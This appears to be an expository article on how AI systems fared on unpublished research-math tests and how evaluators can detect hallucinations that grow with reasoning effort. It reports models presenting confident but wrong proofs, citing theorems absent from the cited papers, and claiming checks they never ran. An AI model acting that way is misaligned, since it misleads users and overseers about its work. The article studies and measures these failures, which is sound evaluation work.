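Just before publication, the organizers gave the questions to OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Google's Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. Each system had one attempt at an answer, without follow-up questions. The organizers used two prompts, one of which told the model not to search the web. Both prompts stated that the question had an answer and asked the model to do its best to answer it rigorously and completely. Neither mentioned that the model could leave a question open.

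The best answers were correct on only two questions, the ninth and the tenth, and both were at least partly similar to published work. The ninth is a variant of a theorem that the question's author had published in 2024. On the tenth, the best AI solution needed less computation than the one by Tamara Kolda, who wrote the question, but its main idea came from an existing paper that it didn't cite. In *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, Kolda explains that she suspected a common source only because the two systems' solutions were so similar, and that she had to find the paper herself.

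Between them, ChatGPT and Gemini produced a confident proof for every problem, as Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reported, but according to the organizers' comments, ChatGPT did not claim a proof for Question 6. That question asks whether every network has a large set of points that are only lightly connected to one another, in a precise sense. ChatGPT said it could not answer and gave a correct upper limit on the size of such a set. Gemini claimed a proof that began with some correct statements but became very vague, and the question's author thought it unlikely that anyone could repair it.

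Question 2 requires a single mathematical object that works in every case. In some attempts, the model constructed a different object for each case and noted that this was an easier problem. In others, it made the same substitution without mentioning it.

Having a relevant source did not always help. Martin Hairer, who wrote question 1, had once posted a very short sketch of a proof on his homepage, and ChatGPT cited it as though it were a detailed proof. In another response, the model began with a false statement about the same subject and reasoned correctly from it to a false conclusion. Checking that each step followed from the one before would not have revealed the error, because it was in the starting statement.

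### OpenAI's own attempts

OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the ten questions and published a proof attempt for each on 14 February. Its researchers at first believed six were likely correct. Within a week, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) had reduced the number to five (problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10). The company withdrew its claim about problem 2 after reading the organizers' commentary and analysis by other mathematicians.

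These five don't measure what the model can do alone, because OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that it retry a strategy that had looked promising, asked it to expand parts of a proof after hearing from experts, and for some problems picked the best of several attempts. But specialists with the whole argument in front of them at first judged the withdrawn proof likely to be right, which shows how hard this kind of answer is to check.

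James Lee, a researcher at OpenAI, said the goal was for the model to "think continuously for many hours and remain highly confident in its conclusions". Such confidence is valuable only if it is lower when a proof is wrong. The ten attempts were published without a probability for each, so readers can't tell whether the model was less confident in the wrong ones.

### A system that declined four problems

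*Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind agent that can finish without giving an answer. One part of the agent generates a proof and another checks it, often over several rounds. Both use Gemini 3 Deep Think or a related model. Once a proof passes, a separate prompt tells Gemini to act as a journal reviewer and judge the proof correct, fixable or wrong.

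The team ran two versions of Aletheia with different base models. Neither returned a solution to problems 1, 3, 4 or 6. On these problems, Aletheia either reported finding no solution or ran out of time. In one case, it had produced a proof of problem 3, but the reviewing prompt rejected it. Human experts then judged the solutions to the other six problems.

| Version | Correct | Not correct | No answer | Hallucination rate |
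|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia A | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2/6 = 33% |
| Aletheia B | 5 | 1 | 4 | 1/5 = 20% |

The table counts version B's proof of problem 8 as correct, although two of the seven experts considered it incomplete. It counts only one error against version B, a proof of problem 5 that used an outdated meaning of a technical term.

These rates are very rough because there were only ten problems, but a system that attempted all ten and got five right would have a rate of 100%. Feng and colleagues built Aletheia to abstain because they suspect that many mathematicians, who have little time to check proofs, would accept fewer solutions in exchange for fewer wrong ones.

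The team's main result is that Aletheia solved six problems, counting the better of the two versions on each. The researchers acknowledge that they used their own expertise to choose. A user without that expertise would have had two conflicting sets of proofs.

When Aletheia declined a problem, this meant only that Aletheia had not found a proof that passed its checks in the time it had. The problem could still be solvable, and OpenAI believes that its model solved problems 4 and 6, with some human help.

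### An error that the checks missed

Aletheia used about ten times as much computation on Problem 7 as the team had seen it use on any previous problem, partly because candidate solutions kept failing the internal check. Version B ended with a correct proof, while Version A ended with a fatally flawed one that the reviewing prompt had classified as fixable and revised.

The flaw concerns the Euler characteristic, a number that for a simple surface equals corners minus edges plus faces. If one finite shape covers another exactly twice, its Euler characteristic is double the other's and therefore even. For example, a sphere has an Euler characteristic of 2 and covers the projective plane, which has an Euler characteristic of 1, twice. Version A applied this rule to shapes that may be infinite, where it can fail. In their commentary on the problem, Abouzaid and colleagues describe an infinite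 shape that covers another twice even though both have an Euler characteristic of 1.

The mistake is hard to notice because the rule holds in nearly every setting where a student would meet it. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) later used the flawed proof to test an AI checker based on GPT-5.4. The model had difficulty refuting the error precisely because it lacked a counterexample and could hardly find one on the web. A checker can therefore be limited by missing information even when the problem itself isn't.

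### The second batch

The first batch was an experiment without formal grading. For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the systems themselves and had experts referee the results. Mathematicians from outside the organizing team contributed ten new problems with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages. The contributors first tried the problems on several models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes. None of these models solved any of the ten problems in the final test, so the batch was probably harder for AI than a random sample of research questions.

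Only publicly available models could take part, which excluded Aletheia and OpenAI's internal models. Besides ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the organizers tested three harnesses, programs that call one or more models many times and have them check or improve the answers. ProofCouncil, from a team based mainly at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, used mostly GPT-5.5 Pro, along with Gemini and Claude. A UCLA team's harness was also built on GPT-5.5 Pro, and Princeton's harness, Momus, used Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each system had 24 hours and no human help.

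Thirty mathematicians graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. At least two experts in the field read each solution and gave it one of four ratings: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions, or reject. The first two counted as a pass. Referees could call an error minor only if they were so sure a specialist could fix it that nobody would need to check the correction.

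The second-to-last column of the table gives the number of failed solutions that included an admission that they were incomplete, according to the organizers' summaries. The last column gives the total cost of the run.

| System | Passed | Failed | Failed and admitted a gap | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 6 | 3 | 1 | $3,186 |
| UCLA | 5 | 5 | 1 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | 5 | 0 | $117 |
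| Momus | 1 | 9 | 3 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil has only nine results because OpenAI server errors left it without an answer to problem 6. ChatGPT and the UCLA harness both solved that problem, and the organizers find it plausible that ProofCouncil would have too. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives ProofCouncil's score as "six or seven" because some answers were on the edge of the passing grade. Together, the systems solved seven of the ten problems.

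Unpublished problems can still resemble published ones. Three systems got passing grades on problem 2, all by adapting a proof that Richard Schwartz, the problem's author, published in 2025. Schwartz had worded the new problem so that a system couldn't simply apply his earlier theorem. He expected a good graduate student who knew the earlier proof to solve the new problem fairly quickly, but thought someone who didn't know it might need years. Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, said the unsolved problems tended to be further from the existing literature, either in subject or in the ideas needed for the proof (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*).

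ProofCouncil spent an average of about $207 on each of the six problems it solved and $648 on each of the three it failed. The failed problems probably cost more because they were harder and a harness keeps working when its checks find faults, just as a single model writes longer chains on hard questions. The costs are therefore weak evidence that more computation leads to worse answers. On problem 3, ProofCouncil passed after spending $712, while ChatGPT spent $16 and failed.

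### A proof that breaks at its key point

ChatGPT's answer to problem 5 is a confident wrong proof. The problem concerns a quantity that spreads along a line like heat while random noise disturbs it everywhere. Wherever the quantity is exactly zero, it gets an extra push. The task is to prove or disprove that the system has at most one invariant distribution, a set of probabilities for its possible states that doesn't change over time. The push is so concentrated that the classical methods don't apply. The three mathematicians who contributed the problem needed four to five weeks to solve it.

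ChatGPT claimed a complete proof with no unproven assumptions. It first showed that an invariant distribution exists, which is fairly easy and was already known. To show that this distribution is unique, it needed a property called absolute continuity. This means that if the known distribution gives a set of states zero probability, the system has zero probability of being there, whatever state it starts from. ChatGPT cited a published result for this property, but the result guarantees it only for "almost every" starting state, and ChatGPT used it as though it held for every one.

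Suppose, for example, that a person is in one of two rooms with no door between them. "Always in room 1" and "always in room 2" are both invariant distributions. Under the first, room 2 has probability zero, so almost every starting point is in room 1. A person who starts there never enters room 2, so the "almost every" version of the property holds even though there are two invariant distributions. To rule out the second, a proof has to cover people who start in room 2, which the "almost every" version leaves out.

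The text gave no sign of doubt. It identified this property as the key point of the proof, then justified it with the incorrect citation. The organizers note that a non-expert would have trouble finding the error. All three referees recommended rejection.

The two harnesses built on the same OpenAI model did better in different ways. ProofCouncil proved a bound on the effect of the push and used it to derive the property that ChatGPT had taken from the literature. Its argument differed from the human one and established a somewhat stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless. The UCLA harness still failed, but its answer listed several conditions that would each be enough to rule out a second distribution and acknowledged that it had proved none of them.

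GPT-5.5 Pro was probably limited by compute on problem 5, where ProofCouncil spent $313 and ChatGPT spent $11. But more compute was not enough by itself, since the UCLA harness spent $642 without success. ProofCouncil also used other companies' models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of thinking time.

### Detailed where it is easy, vague where it is hard

The referees found that many of the failed proofs gave routine steps in great detail but skimmed over the hardest one, often by calling it standard or citing a paper that didn't contain the claimed result. On problem 4, ChatGPT quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who wrote the problem. The paper contains no such theorem. On problem 3, ChatGPT cited the literature for a lemma that would imply a form of an open conjecture.

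These invented sources resemble the announcement and the list of Fellows that gpt-oss-20b "recalled" for John Mylopoulos. Whether a paper contains a particular theorem is close to an arbitrary fact, so a problem that is compute-limited as a whole can have an information-limited step, which the model may fill with a guess. In seven of ChatGPT's ten solutions, including two that passed, referees found citations that were wrong or didn't support the claim.

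Of the 39 solutions, 22 failed, and according to the organizers, only five of those included an admission that they were incomplete. One of the five, Momus's solution to problem 9, was labeled partial at the start but then written mostly as though it were complete. The Princeton team reported that technical faults had corrupted part of its run and that the harness had added disclaimers to some outputs, so some of the caution in Momus's solutions may not have come from the model.

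The prompt, which OpenAI supplied, probably affected ChatGPT's behavior. It told the model to work very hard and not to return "until a complete proof is achieved", which left no acceptable way to stop without a proof. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often ChatGPT 5.5 Pro would have declined if the prompt had allowed it.

ProofCouncil's failure on problem 4 was more useful because its solution made real progress beyond the published literature, and ProofCouncil stated very clearly that it hadn't proved the main result. The attempt cost $951, the most any system spent on a single problem. It gets the same score as ChatGPT's invented theorem when only solved problems are counted.

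### Fewer wrong proofs by October

The third batch addressed this by introducing negative scores, as First Proof (2026) reported on 14 October. A system now does better by giving no answer than a wrong one. Human solutions could now be up to 12 pages long. According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), the five systems included GPT-6 Astra at its maximum reasoning effort, a harness from Anthropic built on Claude Opus 5.5, and a new version of ProofCouncil that mainly used Astra.

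ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, and Astra on its own solved seven. By First Proof's count, each solved two more than in June. Both also became cheaper to run, with ProofCouncil's run costing $1,888 and Astra's $36. Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system.

The problems were different from those in June, so an easier set could explain part of the improvement. But both systems each solved two more problems at much lower cost, on a test that allowed longer proofs, which suggests that the models got better. Unpublished problems were no longer a barrier for the best systems.

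The fifth system, Humanize, built on the open model Kimi K3, solved none of the problems. Its run cost about $2,000, more than 50 times as much as Astra's, and every solution it submitted contained major errors despite repeated checks. The extra computation didn't make up for the weaker model.

Astra's behavior on the three problems it didn't solve is less clear. First Proof refers to ten Astra solutions when it reports that only four had adequate citations. This suggests that Astra submitted a proof for every problem, despite the penalty.

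### Open problems and formal proofs

First Proof's questions are unpublished, but someone has solved them. Open problems are harder to use as a test because nobody knows in advance whether a solution is within reach. FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 open problems, gives each model a fixed budget. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved two within the budget and reportedly five across all attempts. More attempts helped, but someone had to pick out the correct proofs from the failed ones. Solving 3% to 7% of problems that mathematicians had left unsolved is impressive, but the score doesn't show whether Astra admitted that it had failed on the rest.

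In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by a model it had not made public. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) summarizes them. The manuscripts concern 372 open problems, of which OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% and solved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it reports some result on 9% of them and a full solution on about 6%. Each result took about three hours of computation on average.

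About 42% of the results come with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. To write a proof in Lean, the author states the theorem in formal notation and breaks the argument into steps that a program can check. The proof can't skip steps by appealing to "standard arguments", and an invented theorem would fail because Lean wouldn't find a proof of it. This makes Lean a much stricter verifier than a second language model or a human referee.

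A successful check shows only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so someone still has to confirm that this statement means the same as the original problem. If the formal statement contained the mistake from question 2 of the first batch, and required a separate key for each lock instead of a master key, Lean would accept a correct proof of the easier theorem. According to Leech and colleagues, nobody had yet confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements match the original problems.

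Human readers have to check the other 58% of the results, which OpenAI has warned could contain errors. Within four days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues point out that repairs are normal in research mathematics. But there may be more errors, because specialists can't have read hundreds of papers closely in four days.

OpenAI also released only a selection of results, which does not show what the model produced on the roughly 3,600 problems without a published result. The model may have stated that it had no solution, or it may have written thousands of confident proofs that OpenAI's checks then removed. The list of successes would be the same in either case. OpenAI provided its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs.

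### Games with unknown rules

Mathematics has the advantage that a proof can be checked, at least in principle. Games give a different kind of feedback, because players can see what their actions change. ARC-AGI-3, a test by the ARC Prize Foundation, puts AI systems into small games they haven't seen before, without explaining the rules or the goal. The systems have to work these out from that feedback. People can solve all of the games.

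When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported 62.7% for Astra. All the games were new to the models in March, which explains the low scores then, but unfamiliarity was evidently not a lasting obstacle.

At the beginning of a game, a player cannot work out what a button does by thinking and has to press it. If a model guesses a rule wrong, the game soon behaves differently from what the model predicted, and the model can use further reasoning to find a rule that fits. A model trying to recall an obscure date gets no such correction.

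The foundation also published a score of 99.9% for Astra on the same day, but this figure is not comparable with the others because it comes from a different harness, the software around the model. A long game produces more text than a model can easily process at once, so the harness affects how much information about earlier moves stays available to it. For comparisons, the foundation uses a standard harness that treats all companies' models alike. The 99.9% run used one with memory-management features designed by OpenAI. The 37-point difference therefore comes from the harness and not from progress over time. The progress since March is the rise from 0.50% to 62.7%.

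Even that rise can't be attributed to longer thinking alone, because the scores come from different models with different training. An experimenter could also use the games to test confidence, by asking the model before each move how sure it is of the rules it has inferred and comparing its answers with what the game then does.

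## How an evaluator can detect the failure

An overall score can go up while a model makes up more answers to unfamiliar questions. An evaluator can detect this by running the same questions at several effort levels and recording, for each question, whether the extra thinking produced a right or wrong answer. The test doesn't require access to the model's internals.

### Sorting the questions

The evaluator first has to sort the questions the model has enough information to answer from those it doesn't, using different runs from the ones that measure the effect of effort. For example, a model might get each question right half the time at every effort level. If the evaluator labels the questions the model got wrong at low effort "unfamiliar" and reuses those runs to measure the effect, accuracy on these questions will rise from 0% at low effort to about 50% at high effort, although effort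 made no difference.

One way to test whether a model knows a fact is a recall check, which asks for the fact in several other wordings with search turned off. If the model repeatedly answers correctly, it almost certainly knows the fact. Wrong answers are weaker evidence that it doesn't, since a model may have stored a fact that it can't recall. For example, in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), simple classifiers trained on models' internal activations picked the right option more often than the models did. The classifiers learned from questions with known answers, though, which may explain part of their advantage.

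Facts that became public after the model's training cutoff are a safer source of unfamiliar questions. Jackson and colleagues estimate that the answers to fewer than 2% of AA-Omniscience questions first became available in 2025, so an evaluator would have to write new questions. The answers also have to be hard to guess, so asking for the exact number of votes in a two-candidate election is better than asking who won. Unpublished records, such as readings from a laboratory notebook, can also supply such questions.

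An evaluator can also ask for the birthday of an invented person. If nobody has that name, any date the model gives is wrong. But a model may be more likely to decline a question about a name it has never seen than one about a real person who appears only rarely in its training data, so a model that does well on invented people may still give wrong dates for real ones.

The last check is to run each question again with a document that contains the answer. If the model now answers correctly, it understood the question but probably lacked the information or couldn't recall it. If it still fails, the question may be ambiguous, the reference answer may be wrong, or the task may need reasoning that the model can't do. Questions that the model still fails don't belong in the unfamiliar group.

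An evaluator can pair each problem that Kirichenko and colleagues shortened with its intact original. A model that solves the original but declines to answer the shortened version is probably responding to the missing information, but if it declines both, the problem may just be too hard for it.

### Running the questions at each effort level

The evaluator gives the model every question at every effort level, with the same prompt and tools. The prompt should state that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer. The evaluator has to assign the effort levels in advance, because comparing naturally short and long answers can't show whether length caused the errors.

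The evaluator needs a category for unreadable responses, in addition to right, wrong and abstained. Mei and colleagues found that models completed fewer questions in the required format at higher effort, especially in science. Counting these responses as wrong would make long thinking look worse than it is, and counting them as abstentions would make it look more cautious.

Each effort level also needs several runs. In a paper on *evalci*, a free program for comparing test results, Chandrahas (2026) points out that one model's score can differ between two runs by more than the reported gap between two models. Scores vary less on larger tests. Jackson and colleagues ran some models ten times on their 6,000 questions and found almost no variation in the net score. But the net score can stay nearly the same even when the outcomes of many questions change from run to run. Comparing two runs at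 the same effort level shows how many such changes to expect by chance.

### An invented example

The results in this table are invented. A model answers 100 familiar and 100 unfamiliar questions, once at each of two effort levels. The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer.

| Questions | Effort | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Low | 70 | 20 | 10 | 50 |
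| Familiar | High | 82 | 14 | 4 | 68 |
| Unfamiliar | Low | 5 | 25 | 70 | −20 |
| Unfamiliar | High | 6 | 59 | 35 | −53 |
| All 200 | Low | 75 | 45 | 80 | 30 |
| All 200 | High | 88 | 73 | 39 | 15 |

Accuracy over all 200 questions rises from 37.5% to 44%, but the share of wrong answers rises from 22.5% to 36.5%, and the net score falls from 30 points to 15.

High effort gains 18 points per 100 familiar questions and loses 33 per 100 unfamiliar ones, so it improves the pooled net score if fewer than about 35% of the questions, or 18/(18 + 33), are unfamiliar. Someone who rarely asks about obscure facts could reasonably choose high effort for this model.

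The next table follows each unfamiliar question from low to high effort.

| At low effort | Right at high | Wrong at high | Abstained at high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Wrong | 1 | 21 | 3 | 25 |
| Abstained | 1 | 37 | 32 | 70 |
| Total | 6 | 59 | 35 | 100 |

An evaluator can't tell from the totals alone that, at high effort, the model answered 38 questions it had declined before and got 37 of them wrong.

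### Testing paired changes

McNemar's test checks whether such changes could be due to chance. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, describes the exact version, which ignores questions with the same result in both conditions and counts the changes in each direction. If effort made no difference, changes in both directions would be equally likely.

Suppose that 16 familiar questions were right only at high effort and 4 only at low effort. The probability of a split at least this uneven in 20 coin tosses is

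$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{20}{k}\frac{1}{2^{20}} \approx 0.012$$

The test requires a yes-or-no outcome, so the evaluator runs it twice, once on whether each answer is right and once on whether it is wrong. On the unfamiliar questions, 38 answers became wrong and 4 stopped being wrong. Chance would produce a split this uneven less than once in ten million times. Two answers became right and one stopped being right, which is no evidence of a change in accuracy.

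Over all 200 questions, 18 answers changed from wrong to right and 5 from right to wrong, so *p* is 0.011. A paper that tested only pooled accuracy would report a statistically significant benefit from high effort. Treating the two runs as if they used different questions would give a *p* of about 0.19. Pairing the answers by question makes the test more sensitive because it removes differences in difficulty between questions.

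If the evaluator runs each question several times per level, they can't treat every answer as a separate observation. Five answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together, so 500 answers to 100 questions contain much less information than one answer to each of 500 questions. According to Chandrahas, accounting for this can more than triple the margin of error.

An evaluator can estimate the margin of error by resampling whole questions. A program draws 100 questions at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and keeps all the runs of each drawn question together. It computes the difference between effort levels, repeats this thousands of times, and uses the range of the middle 95% of the results as the margin of error. If several questions concern the same person or document, the program should draw them as a group.

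In the invented example, which has one run per level, this gives a range of about 23 to 45 percentage points for the rise in wrong answers on unfamiliar questions. The pooled net score fell by 15 points, but the range for that change is about −36 to +6, so the fall could be due to chance. The gain on familiar questions partly cancels the loss on unfamiliar ones, so an evaluator who tests only the pooled score could miss both.

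Comparing many effort levels also produces false alarms. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) calculates that six independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold have a 26% chance of at least one false positive. Five effort levels make ten pairs, which raises the chance to 40%. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing one comparison in advance, such as lowest against highest, or by correcting for multiple comparisons.

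Holm's correction, for example, divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons for the smallest *p*-value, by one fewer for the next smallest, and so on. Chandrahas applied it to nine models' published MMLU scores and found that three of the eight gaps between neighboring models were not significant, even though the test has 14,042 questions. Those three gaps were 0.8 to 1.3 points. Only total scores were available, so the comparison couldn't be paired, and some of those gaps might have been significant in a paired comparison.

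### Comparing confidence in wrong answers

The evaluator should compare the model's stated confidence at low and high reasoning effort on the questions it got wrong at both levels, as Mei and colleagues did. Comparing all wrong answers at low effort with all wrong answers at high effort can give the opposite result.

Average confidence in wrong answers can fall at high effort even when the model becomes more confident on the questions it gets wrong at both effort levels. In the invented example, there were 21 such unfamiliar questions. Suppose the model's average confidence in its answers to them rose from 62% to 74%, and that it stated 50% for the 38 new wrong answers at high effort. If the 25 wrong answers at low effort averaged 62%, average confidence in all wrong answers would fall from 62% to about 59%.

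This comparison leaves out the questions the model declined at low effort. To include them, the evaluator can do a separate run that asks the model for a best guess and a confidence level. Requiring a guess changes the task, so those results shouldn't go into the counts of wrong answers and abstentions.

### What each measure misses

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose instead that the model always states 90% confidence in its answers to familiar questions and 70% in its answers to unfamiliar ones. At high effort, 82 of its 96 answers to familiar questions and 6 of its 65 answers to unfamiliar ones are right.

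The overconfidence gap is the model's average confidence minus its accuracy on the questions it answered. It is 5 points on the familiar questions, 61 on the unfamiliar ones and 27 overall. Expected calibration error (ECE) is also 27 points (0.27), because the model is overconfident in both groups. If a model is overconfident in one group and underconfident in another, the errors can cancel out in the overall gap but not in ECE.

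Neither measure counts abstentions. If the model answered half as many unfamiliar questions with the same confidence and success rate, its gap on them would still be 61 points, but it would give half as many wrong answers.

AUROC is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, so it measures only how confidence ranks the answers. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) uses it because models often misjudge the scale when they state their confidence as a number. But if a model became five points more confident in every answer, its AUROC wouldn't change, so the measure can miss a general rise in overconfidence.

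Mixing easy and hard questions can also inflate AUROC. In this example, the overall AUROC is 0.87 because most right answers are to familiar questions and most wrong answers are to unfamiliar ones. Within each group, the model's stated confidence is the same for every question, so AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. The evaluator should therefore report AUROC separately for each group.

An error-coverage curve shows how a model's error rate changes as a user lowers the confidence required to accept an answer. Lowering this threshold raises the share of questions answered (coverage) and usually the share of those answers that are wrong. The invented model has the same two confidence levels at both reasoning efforts, so each of its curves has two points.

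| Effort | Accepting only 90% confidence | Accepting every answer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 45% answered, 22% of those wrong | 60% answered, 38% of those wrong |
| High | 48% answered, 15% of those wrong | 81% answered, 45% of those wrong |

With a threshold of 90%, high effort is better, because it improves the familiar answers and the threshold removes the unfamiliar ones. A user who accepts every answer gets more errors. The curve shows what a good threshold can achieve, so the evaluator should also mark the point that the model's own abstentions produce. A threshold that works on one mix of questions may fail on another.

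The hallucination rate is easy to game, because a model that abstains from every question gives no wrong answers and so has a rate of 0%. Such extreme caution seems rare in practice, since the most cautious model that Jackson and colleagues tested still attempted 42% of the questions.

The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. On the invented familiar questions, high effort gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but the rate rises from 20/30, or 67%, to 14/18, or 78%. The model turned many of its wrong answers and abstentions into right ones, and it answered most of the remaining 18 questions wrongly instead of abstaining. Zhao and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy, hallucinations and abstentions together. The familiar questions would expose a model that always abstains, because it would get none of them right.

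### Agreement between repeated answers

The repeated runs can also serve as a warning for individual answers. If a model names a different year each time, it is probably guessing. A simple measure is the share of answers that match the most common one. Semantic entropy, which *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) describes, first groups answers by meaning, so that "1993" and "It was in 1993" count as the same. It then calculates the entropy of the groups:

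$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the share of answers in group $j$. The entropy is zero if all ten answers agree and about 1.5 bits if they split into groups of five, three and two.

Del and colleagues tested agreement and stated confidence on three open reasoning models, including gpt-oss-20b at high effort. The table gives the average AUROC and the number of answers drawn per question. The last column averages the two signals.

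| Subject | Confidence, 1 answer | Confidence, 8 answers | Agreement, 8 answers | Both, 2 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 |
| Other science | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 |
| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 |

Combining the model's stated confidence with the agreement between its answers worked better with two answers than either signal alone did with eight, so an evaluator can get a useful warning from only a few answers. Law was the weakest subject, with an AUROC of 0.574 for a single stated confidence and 0.681 for both signals over eight answers. Most of the questions were multiple choice, where guesses agree by chance more often than they do on open questions, such as one asking for a date.

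In a separate comparison, Del and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b the same total number of tokens for either many short reasoning chains or fewer long ones. Agreement among the answers was a much worse indicator of correctness when the chains were long. An evaluator therefore can't assume that an agreement threshold chosen at low reasoning effort will work at high effort.

Checking whether a model's answers agree can't detect a mistake the model keeps repeating. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 extra answers to each trivia or science question from four small non-reasoning models. They called an error self-consistent if all the answers had the same wrong meaning. Semantic entropy detected errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 when the wrong answers varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 when they were self-consistent. Some drop is expected, because self-consistent errors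 are defined by the agreement between answers. More worryingly, larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many self-consistent ones.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, found the same problem in answers to which a model assigned at least 95% probability, measured from its token probabilities rather than its stated confidence. In models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, 68% of these near-certain errors came out identically in ten further samples. Training base models into chat assistants multiplied the number of such errors by 10 to 35. The counts differ somewhat between experiments, but all show a large increase. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on the base models and 0.51, close to chance, on the chat models.

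Disagreement among a model's answers is therefore stronger evidence of an error than agreement is of a correct answer. A second model can help catch errors that the first repeats, because different models often make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that on the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time.

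An evaluator also has to check that a detector doesn't use the answer key. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.999 for a score based on ten repeated answers from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. The score appears to count how many of the ten were correct, which requires the answer key. The model's stated confidence was at its maximum on 97.7% of the questions and had an AUROC of 0.554.

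### Signals inside the model

With an open model, an evaluator can train a probe to predict from the activations whether an answer will be right. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, read the activations after the question but before the model had written anything. They averaged the activations for questions that the model went on to answer correctly ($\mu_{\text{right}}$) and incorrectly ($\mu_{\text{wrong}}$), and took the difference as a direction:

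$$w = \mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

Here $h$ is the activation for a new question and $\mu$ is the midpoint between the two averages. A higher score means the activation lies further toward the "right" side. As few as 160 example questions were enough to find a fairly reliable direction.

A probe trained on general trivia also worked on questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals, where it was more accurate than the models' stated confidence, but it failed on grade-school mathematics. The probe's score tended to be low when a model answered "I don't know" without being prompted to. Because the probe is applied before the model starts reasoning, the effort level doesn't affect its score, so an evaluator could use it to help sort factual questions by familiarity.

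It is less clear whether such a probe detects knowledge specific to the model being tested. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) compared predictions of a model's success based on its own activations with predictions based on other models' activations for the same question. Overall, the two worked about equally well. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so a probe can do well by recognizing obscure questions. On questions where one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own activations had an advantage of around 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics.

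Most evidence on transfer to new subjects is less encouraging than the trivia result. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes generally fail on new tasks, although some pairs of tasks are similar enough for them to work. Tan and colleagues' probes had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors from the dataset they were trained on, and 0.69 to 0.79 on self-consistent errors from the other dataset. Adding a second model's activations raised the AUROC on the other dataset to 0.79 to 0.88.

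Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found an even larger drop. A simple probe had an AUROC of 0.80 on one dataset and 0.51 on another. The first dataset mixed three tasks, and one of them, turning structured data into text, produced far more errors than the others. A rule that flagged every answer to that task, without looking at the answer, had an AUROC of 0.71, close to the 0.75 of the best specialized detector. Similarly, a probe tested on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar questions could get a good score just by telling the two kinds of question apart. These tests used answers based on supplied text, so the results may not fully apply to answers recalled from memory.

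A probe that ranks answers well may still give misleading probabilities when the error rate changes. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports good calibration on its test as a whole, where the error rate was 35%, but worse calibration on individual tasks with other error rates. Error rates differ greatly between familiar and unfamiliar questions.

An evaluator should also compare any probe with simpler signals. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that confidence computed from a model's output detected errors better than probes in every model with more than 410 million parameters. But in the Gemma experiment, probes beat an entropy measure computed from the output. None of these probe studies compared several effort levels. Users of closed models also can't read the activations that probes need.

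### Reading the reasoning for invented checks

When the full reasoning is available, an evaluator can look for claims about checks that never happened. The evaluator marks every claim to have opened a page, run a search or consulted a document, and compares it with the log of tool calls. In a closed-book test the log is empty, so all such claims are false.

A model's claims to remember something are harder to judge. When gpt-oss-20b wrote that it recalled John Mylopoulos's entry in a list of Fellows, it could have been drawing on a real page from its training data. The evaluator has to look up the source to find out. A phrase such as "we can check his CV" may also be a plan rather than a claim to have checked it.

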